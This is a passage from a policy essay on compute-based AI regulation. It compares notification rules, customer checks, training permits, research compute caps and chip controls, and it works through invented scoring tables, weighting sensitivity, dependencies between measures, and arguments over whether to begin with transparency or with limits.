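| ARI | Function of the regulator | No place for a cap; the nearest item is a reported metric under transparency |
| Saeri and colleagues | Type of control | Governance and oversight, which includes ratios of safety to capability resources |

Each scheme sorts the measures for a different user, so none of these answers is wrong. Sorting by purpose is probably the most useful for a legislature choosing among compute-based measures, because it shows which goals no measure serves and which measures duplicate each other. But the legislature would need to add a subgoal for pace and, as ARI does, keep the threshold separate from the duties.

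### Objections to a goals-based standard

Any list of goals assumes some agreement about what AI policy is for. Glasser expects experts to disagree over the details, but argues that grouping measures by goal gives those disagreements a structure. For instance, two people who both want regulatory visibility can compare their methods of getting it. Glasser also thinks experts already agree on enough basic measures for governments to begin.

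This is a good reply to people who disagree about means, but not to people who reject one of the subgoals. People who worry about concentrated power would see "increase government control of AI" as a danger in itself. A narrower subgoal, such as giving governments the power to stop dangerous development, subject to court review, might win their support.

Glasser concedes that the standard has gaps and represents mainstream recommendations, but expects most new ideas to fit after minor updates. Pacing is a fair test of that claim, and it seems to need a new subgoal. In a reply to the reader who raised international cooperation, Glasser also preferred to avoid controversial measures and include those that most people accept as viable in principle. This would make the standard easier for governments to endorse, but it could exclude training caps and pauses, whose merits governments most need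 help assessing.

Glasser suggests using MIT's list to check whether the standard is complete. This would be a weak check for compute-based measures. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their 13 documents mostly concern organizations that develop or deploy AI and pay less attention to regulators. A standard could therefore cover nearly everything on the list and still omit permits or chip controls, which only governments can impose.

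Overlap between categories is a less serious problem. Glasser assumes that a measure can serve more than one goal, so overlap is intended. It does no harm when a government uses the standard to look up its options, but it would mislead anyone who compared measures by counting their subgoals. In the placement table, a training permit serves three subgoals and a notice serves two, but that doesn't make the permit better. If Glasser had split "secure AI from bad actors" into theft and misuse, some measures would have gained a subgoal without any change in what they do.

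The standard also assumes that AI could cause a catastrophe, and Glasser accepts that it may not be useful to people who doubt this. Glasser replies that governments and investors already consider major disruption plausible, at least in military and economic matters, and that people with almost any view of the risks can accept aims such as preventing misuse. The first point is weaker than it needs to be, because someone can expect AI to disrupt the labor market without expecting a catastrophe.

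The presumption matters more for some measures than for others. Notices of training runs would be useful even to a government that only wanted to know whether its defense industry could rely on frontier models, and the Commerce Department gave that reason for its 2024 proposal. Customer checks can help enforce ordinary export rules. But a worldwide training cap of 10^24 FLOP is very hard to justify to anyone who thinks a catastrophe is unlikely.

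## Ranking the measures

"Priority" can mean several things, and people who disagree about which compute-based measure should have it are sometimes answering different questions:

- What matters most? This is the measure that would do the most good if it worked.
- What must come first? This is the measure that others depend on.
- Where would the next effort do the most good? This depends on what governments have already done and on what a little more money, research or political support could change.

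The most important measure may not be the one to adopt first or the one that most needs further work. Someone could think that a worldwide training cap matters most, that governments need a chip register before they can enforce the cap, and that the next researcher a think tank hires should work on verification. The best use of further work also depends on the place. The EU already requires notice of large training runs, so a similar rule would add almost nothing there, but the United States has no such federal requirement.

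One way to find neglected areas is to compare experts' concerns with the topics governments write about. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, did this for 14 sectors of the economy and 24 AI risks, using 684 federal documents. They put experts' vulnerability ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, then subtracted the share of documents on each risk that mention the sector. If experts rated health care 4 out of 5 for some risk, which converts to 0.75, and 30% of the documents on that risk mentioned health care, the gap would be 0.45. Finance and health care got less attention than their ratings would suggest.

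A similar comparison for compute-based measures would make permits and caps look badly neglected, since hardly any law contains them. But lawmakers may have left a measure out because it is a bad idea. Hung and colleagues also warn that general laws outside their collection may cover risks that the collected documents don't.

### What to compare

A legislature would want to know how much each measure contributes to each subgoal, how feasible it is, what it costs and how soon it would work. Two criteria that are easier to forget are how quickly better algorithms would weaken the measure and how hard it would be to undo if it turned out to be a mistake.

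*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) discusses seven factors for designing AI rules, several of which affect how much weight these criteria deserve. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that preventing harm is worth more when the harm would be irreversible, or so fast that nobody could respond in time. A rule that is slow to take effect is therefore a poor answer to a fast cyberattack, even if it does well on other criteria. They also ask whether a measure concentrates power, which matters for any measure that increases government control.

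A measure needs more than an expiry clause to be reversible. Bommasani and colleagues point out that early policy choices can shape everything built on them, as happened with the internet. The entries below are judgments based on how the measures work.

| Measure | Cost | Speed | If algorithms improve | If it proves a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Low | Months | Misses more models unless the threshold falls | Easy to repeal, but a leak is permanent |
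| Customer checks | Moderate | Months, since billing records exist | Miss more customers, who need fewer chips | Easy to repeal |
| Training permits | High, mostly from delay | A year or more | Miss more models unless the threshold falls | Harder to repeal once companies with permits benefit from them |
| Research compute cap | High for the largest companies | Months to start, longer to verify | Holds up better, because it also limits the experiments that improve algorithms | Easy to lift, but a lost lead may not return |
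| Chip controls | High for chip makers | Export rules quickly, new hardware in years | Weaken as fewer chips suffice | Hard to undo once rivals make their own chips |

### A scored example

People often combine criteria by giving each measure a score. The example below is invented to show how such scoring behaves. Each measure gets 0 to 3 points for its contribution to three of the subgoals: regulatory visibility, government control and security from bad actors. Feasibility runs from 0 to 1.

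| Measure | Visibility | Control | Bad actors | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Customer checks | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Training permits | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Research compute cap | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Chip controls | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |

To get a total, multiply each score by the weight of its subgoal, add the results, and multiply the sum by feasibility. If visibility has a weight of 0.6 and the other two subgoals 0.2 each, the total for notification is

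(0.6 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0) × 0.9 = 1.80

The weight of 0.6 can go to any of the three subgoals:

| Measure | Mostly visibility | Mostly control | Mostly bad actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 1.80 | 1.08 | 0.72 |
| Customer checks | 1.08 | 0.84 | 1.08 |
| Training permits | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Research compute cap | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Chip controls | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

Notification ranks first by a wide margin when visibility has the most weight. It also ranks first when control has the most weight, even though it has only one point for control, because the weighted scores are multiplied by feasibility. Before that multiplication, notification is last under the control-heavy weights: permits score 2.4, the research cap and chip controls 2.0 each, customer checks 1.4 and notification 1.2.

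Under the control-heavy weights, permits take first place from notification once their feasibility exceeds 0.45, and at 0.6 they lead clearly with a score of 1.44. Much of the disagreement over permits could therefore be about whether they are politically and administratively feasible, even among people who agree on what permits would achieve.

The two stages of the calculation also measure priority in different senses. The sum before multiplying by feasibility is closest to how much a measure matters. The final total is closer to the good we can expect from proposing it, if we read feasibility as the chance of getting a version that works.

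Neither number directly shows where to direct further effort. Under the control-heavy weights, raising a measure's feasibility by 0.1 would add 0.24 to the total for permits but only 0.12 for notification. Someone who cared mainly about control might therefore do more good by working on permits, even though notification has the higher total. But the same campaign might achieve much more for one measure than for another, and the table has no information about that.

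Feasibility also has several components. In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, at least 91% of experts considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible, so technical feasibility would barely have changed a ranking. The differences in feasibility in the invented example would have to come mostly from politics, law and enforcement.

### Who chooses the weights

One objection to scoring is that the weights are arbitrary. Published methods have the same problem, and their results show how much the choice of weights matters.

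Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, built a system that searches for good packages of policies against three harms from AI in the media, such as political manipulation. It scores each package as follows:

score = α × harm reduction − β × cost + γ × public support

The system estimates harm reduction by having a language model rewrite short stories about a harm as if the policies were in force. A model then rates how severe and widespread the harm is before and after the rewrite. Experts on the team rated the costs, and members of the public rated how much they wanted each policy. For political manipulation alone, 31 policies can be combined into more than two billion packages, so the system uses a search method that keeps and recombines the best ones it finds.

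The researchers then changed the weights α, β and γ:

| Weights for harm, cost and support | Average number of policies chosen | Average fall in severity, on a scale of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 1 | 1.28 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 2 | 1.42 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 5 | 1.58 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 11 | 1.76 |

The same evidence supports one policy or 11, depending on the weights. Even readers with no view on the right weights can see that the gains shrink quickly, since going from five policies to 11 lowers severity by only another 0.18 points.

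The result depends partly on the formula, which adds up the costs of all the policies in a package but averages their public support. Adding a policy always raises the cost, but it raises average support only if the policy is more popular than the average of the others. This biases the search towards small packages, which isn't apparent from the weights alone.

Barnett and colleagues handle feasibility better than the invented example, which multiplies by it. They recommend excluding any policy that even one expert considers legally or technically impossible. When they ignored cost, their search often chose such policies. Multiplying by a low feasibility only lowers a measure's score, so an unconstitutional permit law could still outrank a lawful but modest measure. Exclusion suits legal and technical barriers better than political ones, because political feasibility can change within a year,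 as it did for limits on research compute.

In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) accept that no framework for policy analysis is neutral, so they make their choices visible for users to dispute. The instrument measures how strongly a proposal's text relates to five objectives: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. It does not judge whether the proposal would work, so it is a reasonable way to sort through hundreds of bills but a poor way to choose between compute-based measures. A bill that requires safety documents and a bill that caps research could get similar scores.

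Showing the weights doesn't help if two criteria are the same one under different names. Belfield ranks three ways to organize a project for building advanced AI (private, national, or led by the United States with its allies) on seven criteria, where 1 is the best rank. If we add up the ranks, the allied project gets 10, and the private and national ones tie at 16. But three of the criteria ("non-adversarial", "peaceful" and "not prone to misuse") produce identical rankings. If we count them once instead of three times, the allied project gets 8, the national one 10 and the private one 12, so the tie disappears even though the ranking on each criterion is unchanged.

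If critics say the weights are arbitrary, a reasonable reply is to try many sets and see which results hold. In the invented example, the research cap comes last under all three sets of weights, so choosing a different one of the three wouldn't change its position. Its position still depends on the scores and on the lack of a subgoal about pace, even though pacing is the cap's main purpose, so a supporter of pacing would be right to reject the whole table rather than argue about the weights.

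### False precision

The scores look more exact than the guesses that produced them. Under the control-heavy weights, notification scores 1.08 and chip controls score 1.00. Raising the feasibility of chip controls from 0.5 to 0.55 would bring their score to 1.10 and reverse the order, and nobody can estimate feasibility that precisely.

If each feasibility figure could be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, notification would still rank first with the weights that favor visibility. It would score between 1.60 and 2.00, and customer checks, the next-highest measure, would score between 0.90 and 1.26. With the weights that favor control, notification would score between 0.96 and 1.20 and chip controls between 0.80 and 1.20, so either could rank first.

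The points have a similar weakness, since three points may not mean three times as much as one. If the scores 0, 1, 2 and 3 were changed to 0, 1, 3 and 9, notification would still lead under the control-heavy weights, but customer checks would fall from third place to last. The new scale mostly rewards measures that do one thing very well, whereas customer checks do fairly well at several.

Real raters also disagree. In the data that Barnett and colleagues used to develop their system, members of the public rated the severity, scale and plausibility of the same stories, and their agreement averaged only 0.07 on a measure where 1 is perfect. The cost experts agreed moderately, at 0.48 on a different measure. Averages from many raters can still be useful, which is why the researchers collected a larger set of ratings, but small differences between policies mean little.

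The format in which people answer also changes the order. When Ojanen and colleagues had European experts rank priorities for AI governance, citizen participation came last, although several experts stressed its importance in their comments. One explained that governments first need mechanisms for the participation to feed into, a point about sequence that a ranking by importance doesn't capture.

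Hung and colleagues ask readers to use their scores only for relative ranking, not to judge the size of the gaps between scores. For compute-based measures, even a ranking may be too precise. Sorting them into a few broad groups, with reasons for each placement, would convey nearly everything a careful scoring exercise could support.

### Measures that work only together

Adding up separate scores assumes that the value of each measure doesn't depend on what else a government does. This is often false for compute-based measures. Permits need notification, because a permit office can't refuse a training run it doesn't know about. A permit system would also include notice, so the two measures' visibility points overlap, and a government that adopted both would not get all five points.

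Limits on compute may also need to be paired with other measures. MIRI's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that better data and algorithms would keep improving AI, so a training cap could score well on its own yet achieve little without restrictions on research. A limit on compute also makes a ban on research easier to enforce, since researchers need compute to test their ideas.

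Barnett and colleagues partly solve this by judging harm reduction for whole packages. Their system can in principle detect that two policies reinforce each other, provided the language model's rewritten stories reflect this. Their cost term still adds up separate figures, so it would not account for two measures being able to share the same records or inspectors.

Suppose, in the invented example, that permits score only 0.3 for feasibility now but would score 0.6 once a notification system was running, because officials would have records and experience. Under the control-heavy weights, the total for permits would rise from 0.72 to 1.44. A table that scores measures one at a time leaves out this gain of 0.72, which is two-thirds of notification's own total of 1.08.

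### What has to come first

Asking what each measure depends on gives a different kind of ranking, which needs no weights. For measures that rely on training compute, the order is roughly this:

1. A counting standard sets out which operations count and how to convert hours on different chips into one unit.
2. Thresholds and reports use that standard to determine who has duties and to create records.
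3. Verification checks the records against chip-hours, electricity use and inspections.
4. Caps and permits forbid what the records show, once officials can tell whether the records are true.

A counting standard prevents nothing by itself, so in the scored example it would get zero for control and for bad actors, and perhaps one point for visibility. But without one, a developer that had used 9 × 10^24 FLOP for its main training run and 3 × 10^24 to generate training data could claim to be above or below a 10^25 threshold. A research cap would be just as uncertain if each company could choose how to convert between chips, as SB 27 allows.

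CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that large companies already track their compute internally and cloud providers give customers tools for doing so, but the industry has no common standard for documenting it. Companies already use accounting standards for money, energy and carbon emissions. Because most of the compute records already exist, a standard for organizing them would take little work compared with nearly all the measures that depend on it.

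Two very different plans follow much the same order. Belfield wants governments to start with unique identities for advanced chips and a register, which could begin with reports from only six companies: NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The next steps are a record of who is responsible for each chip, with random audits, and then security features in the chips themselves. In the last step, countries would withhold chips from states that lack proper safeguards. Governments wouldn't have to commit to that step at the start, because the earlier ones would improve ordinary export controls anyway.

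Scher and colleagues want to halt frontier development, but the path they outline also starts with record-keeping. The United States and China would first track chips and fund research on verification. Second, they would notify each other of major training runs and exchange confidential annual disclosures about important AI systems, including the location and capacity of data centers. Third, they would negotiate the ban on large runs and test ways to check how chips are used. The full agreement would come fourth. They present this as a possible path, not a recommendation, but it shows that even people who consider limits the most important measure would need other measures first.

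A measure that depends on others may take so long to prepare that work on it has to start at once. Suppose, for illustration, that a counting standard takes three months, a reporting law six months and a verification system 18 months. Done one after another, they take 27 months, but if engineers start on verification immediately, all three could be ready in 18. Hardware for monitoring chips takes years to design and manufacture, so waiting for the reporting law before funding it would waste time.

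Even an excellent standard for counting compute will do little more than improve reporting if no government follows it with a limit or a serious inspection program. People who hope those later steps never happen can conveniently argue that more information is needed first.

### The case for starting with visibility

The most common argument for putting visibility first is that governments know too little to write good rules. If they act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave society exposed. Singer and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" and see California's SB 53 as a way out, because it produces evidence for later laws.

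Bommasani and colleagues make a similar argument for reporting incidents, which they call a "critical first step" towards judging the costs and benefits of regulation. A company has to report only when something goes wrong, and regulators can learn about harms that nobody thought to list in advance. But handling the reports can be expensive for the government. For mandatory reports of cyber incidents in the United States, the estimated cost is billions of dollars over ten years.

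Others arrive at visibility measures by looking for policies they are unlikely to regret. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes, among other measures, disclosure of how far companies have automated AI research, so that outside experts can model the trend. Some of the 23 recommendations in a 2026 report by the think tank IFP aim to create "option value" for cooperation with other countries, for example by preparing verification measures through the US dialogue with China.

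Choosing low-regret measures avoids weights almost entirely. A measure qualifies if people with different views of AI risk would all be glad to have it, which favors notification and counting standards. The drawback is that this method excludes burdensome measures, such as a training cap, even though one might turn out to be necessary.

The main objection to starting with transparency legislation is that there may not be time to add binding rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticizes Amodei for saying that such legislation is the right place to start on loss of control. It argues that transparency first and binding rules later is a sensible sequence in general, but looks dangerously naive for someone who expects powerful AI within one or two years, because governments move slowly. By November 2026 Amodei, the leading industry advocate of starting with transparency,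 was proposing a legal speed limit, so he no longer thought transparency was enough.

### The case for starting with limits

People who would start with limits think governments may lose the chance to impose them. *The Closing Window*, a June 2026 paper by the MIRI Technical Governance Team, describes how governments could become unable to slow or stop advanced AI. Scher and colleagues argue that the longer an agreement takes, the more likely it is that AI will speed up its own development, that chips will spread more widely, and that more companies will be able to make them. Each would make limits harder to enforce.

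*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) also calls for preventing anyone from building superintelligence. Its website lists hard caps on compute among four measures that it describes as possible with today's technology, but only if governments act decisively now. The list still begins with tracking and verifying the use of compute, as MIRI's sequence does.

The disagreement is partly about whether a better rule later is worth the risk of having no rule. Suppose a limit written today would do 60 units of good, and one written after a year of reports would do 100. If we ignore any harm during that year, waiting is better only if the chance of losing the ability to act is below 40%. Someone who expects AI to automate its own development in 2027 could easily put the chance higher, while someone who expects this in the 2040s would put it close to zero. Improving the scores for individual measures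 would not resolve this difference.

Limits still depend on verification, however urgent they are. SB 27 comes closest to starting with limits, and one of its main weaknesses is that it allows 18 months without mandatory independent verification. Urgency is therefore a better reason to start building verification immediately than to do without it. It is also a reason to adopt temporary limits that are easy to check, and a pause on the very largest training runs would be easier to check than a percentage limit on a company's research.

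### The case for starting with tests and company rules

Another group would rank compute lower. In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, incident reporting, outside audits and pre-release risk assessments did best. All three concern what a model does. Bommasani and colleagues advise against using compute thresholds alone. They find thresholds based on risk evaluations promising, but admit it is unclear which evaluations regulators can trust.

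Curl and Rozenshtein argue more generally that rules applied early in the supply chain, to chips or cloud computing, are blunter than rules for the companies that deploy AI, which know more about how people use it. They also recommend strengthening defenses where possible instead of trying to keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them, because restrictions are difficult, require centralized power and can take away benefits. On that view, better cybersecurity or vaccine development might deserve additional funding before any measure discussed here. But they see more value in controlling compute when the people responsible are foreign, anonymous or otherwise beyond the reach of courts.

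Opinion is mixed. Ojanen and colleagues asked experts which stage of the AI lifecycle EU regulation should prioritize, and the experts ranked infrastructure and computing power as a key lever. Policymakers could agree with both results, because regulators can use a lever to make companies do something else, such as submit to audits.

When the frontier consists of a handful of well-known companies, regulators have less need for a compute filter to identify early which models to test, the usual argument for having one. A legislature could cover these companies through their spending on AI research, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, and require tests of every major model without measuring compute. So the order of dependence applies only to rules that use compute. A government can start auditing the companies it already knows without a compute count, but it needs one to find a developer it hasn't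 heard of, to notice an unusually large run before it begins, or to limit how much a company trains.
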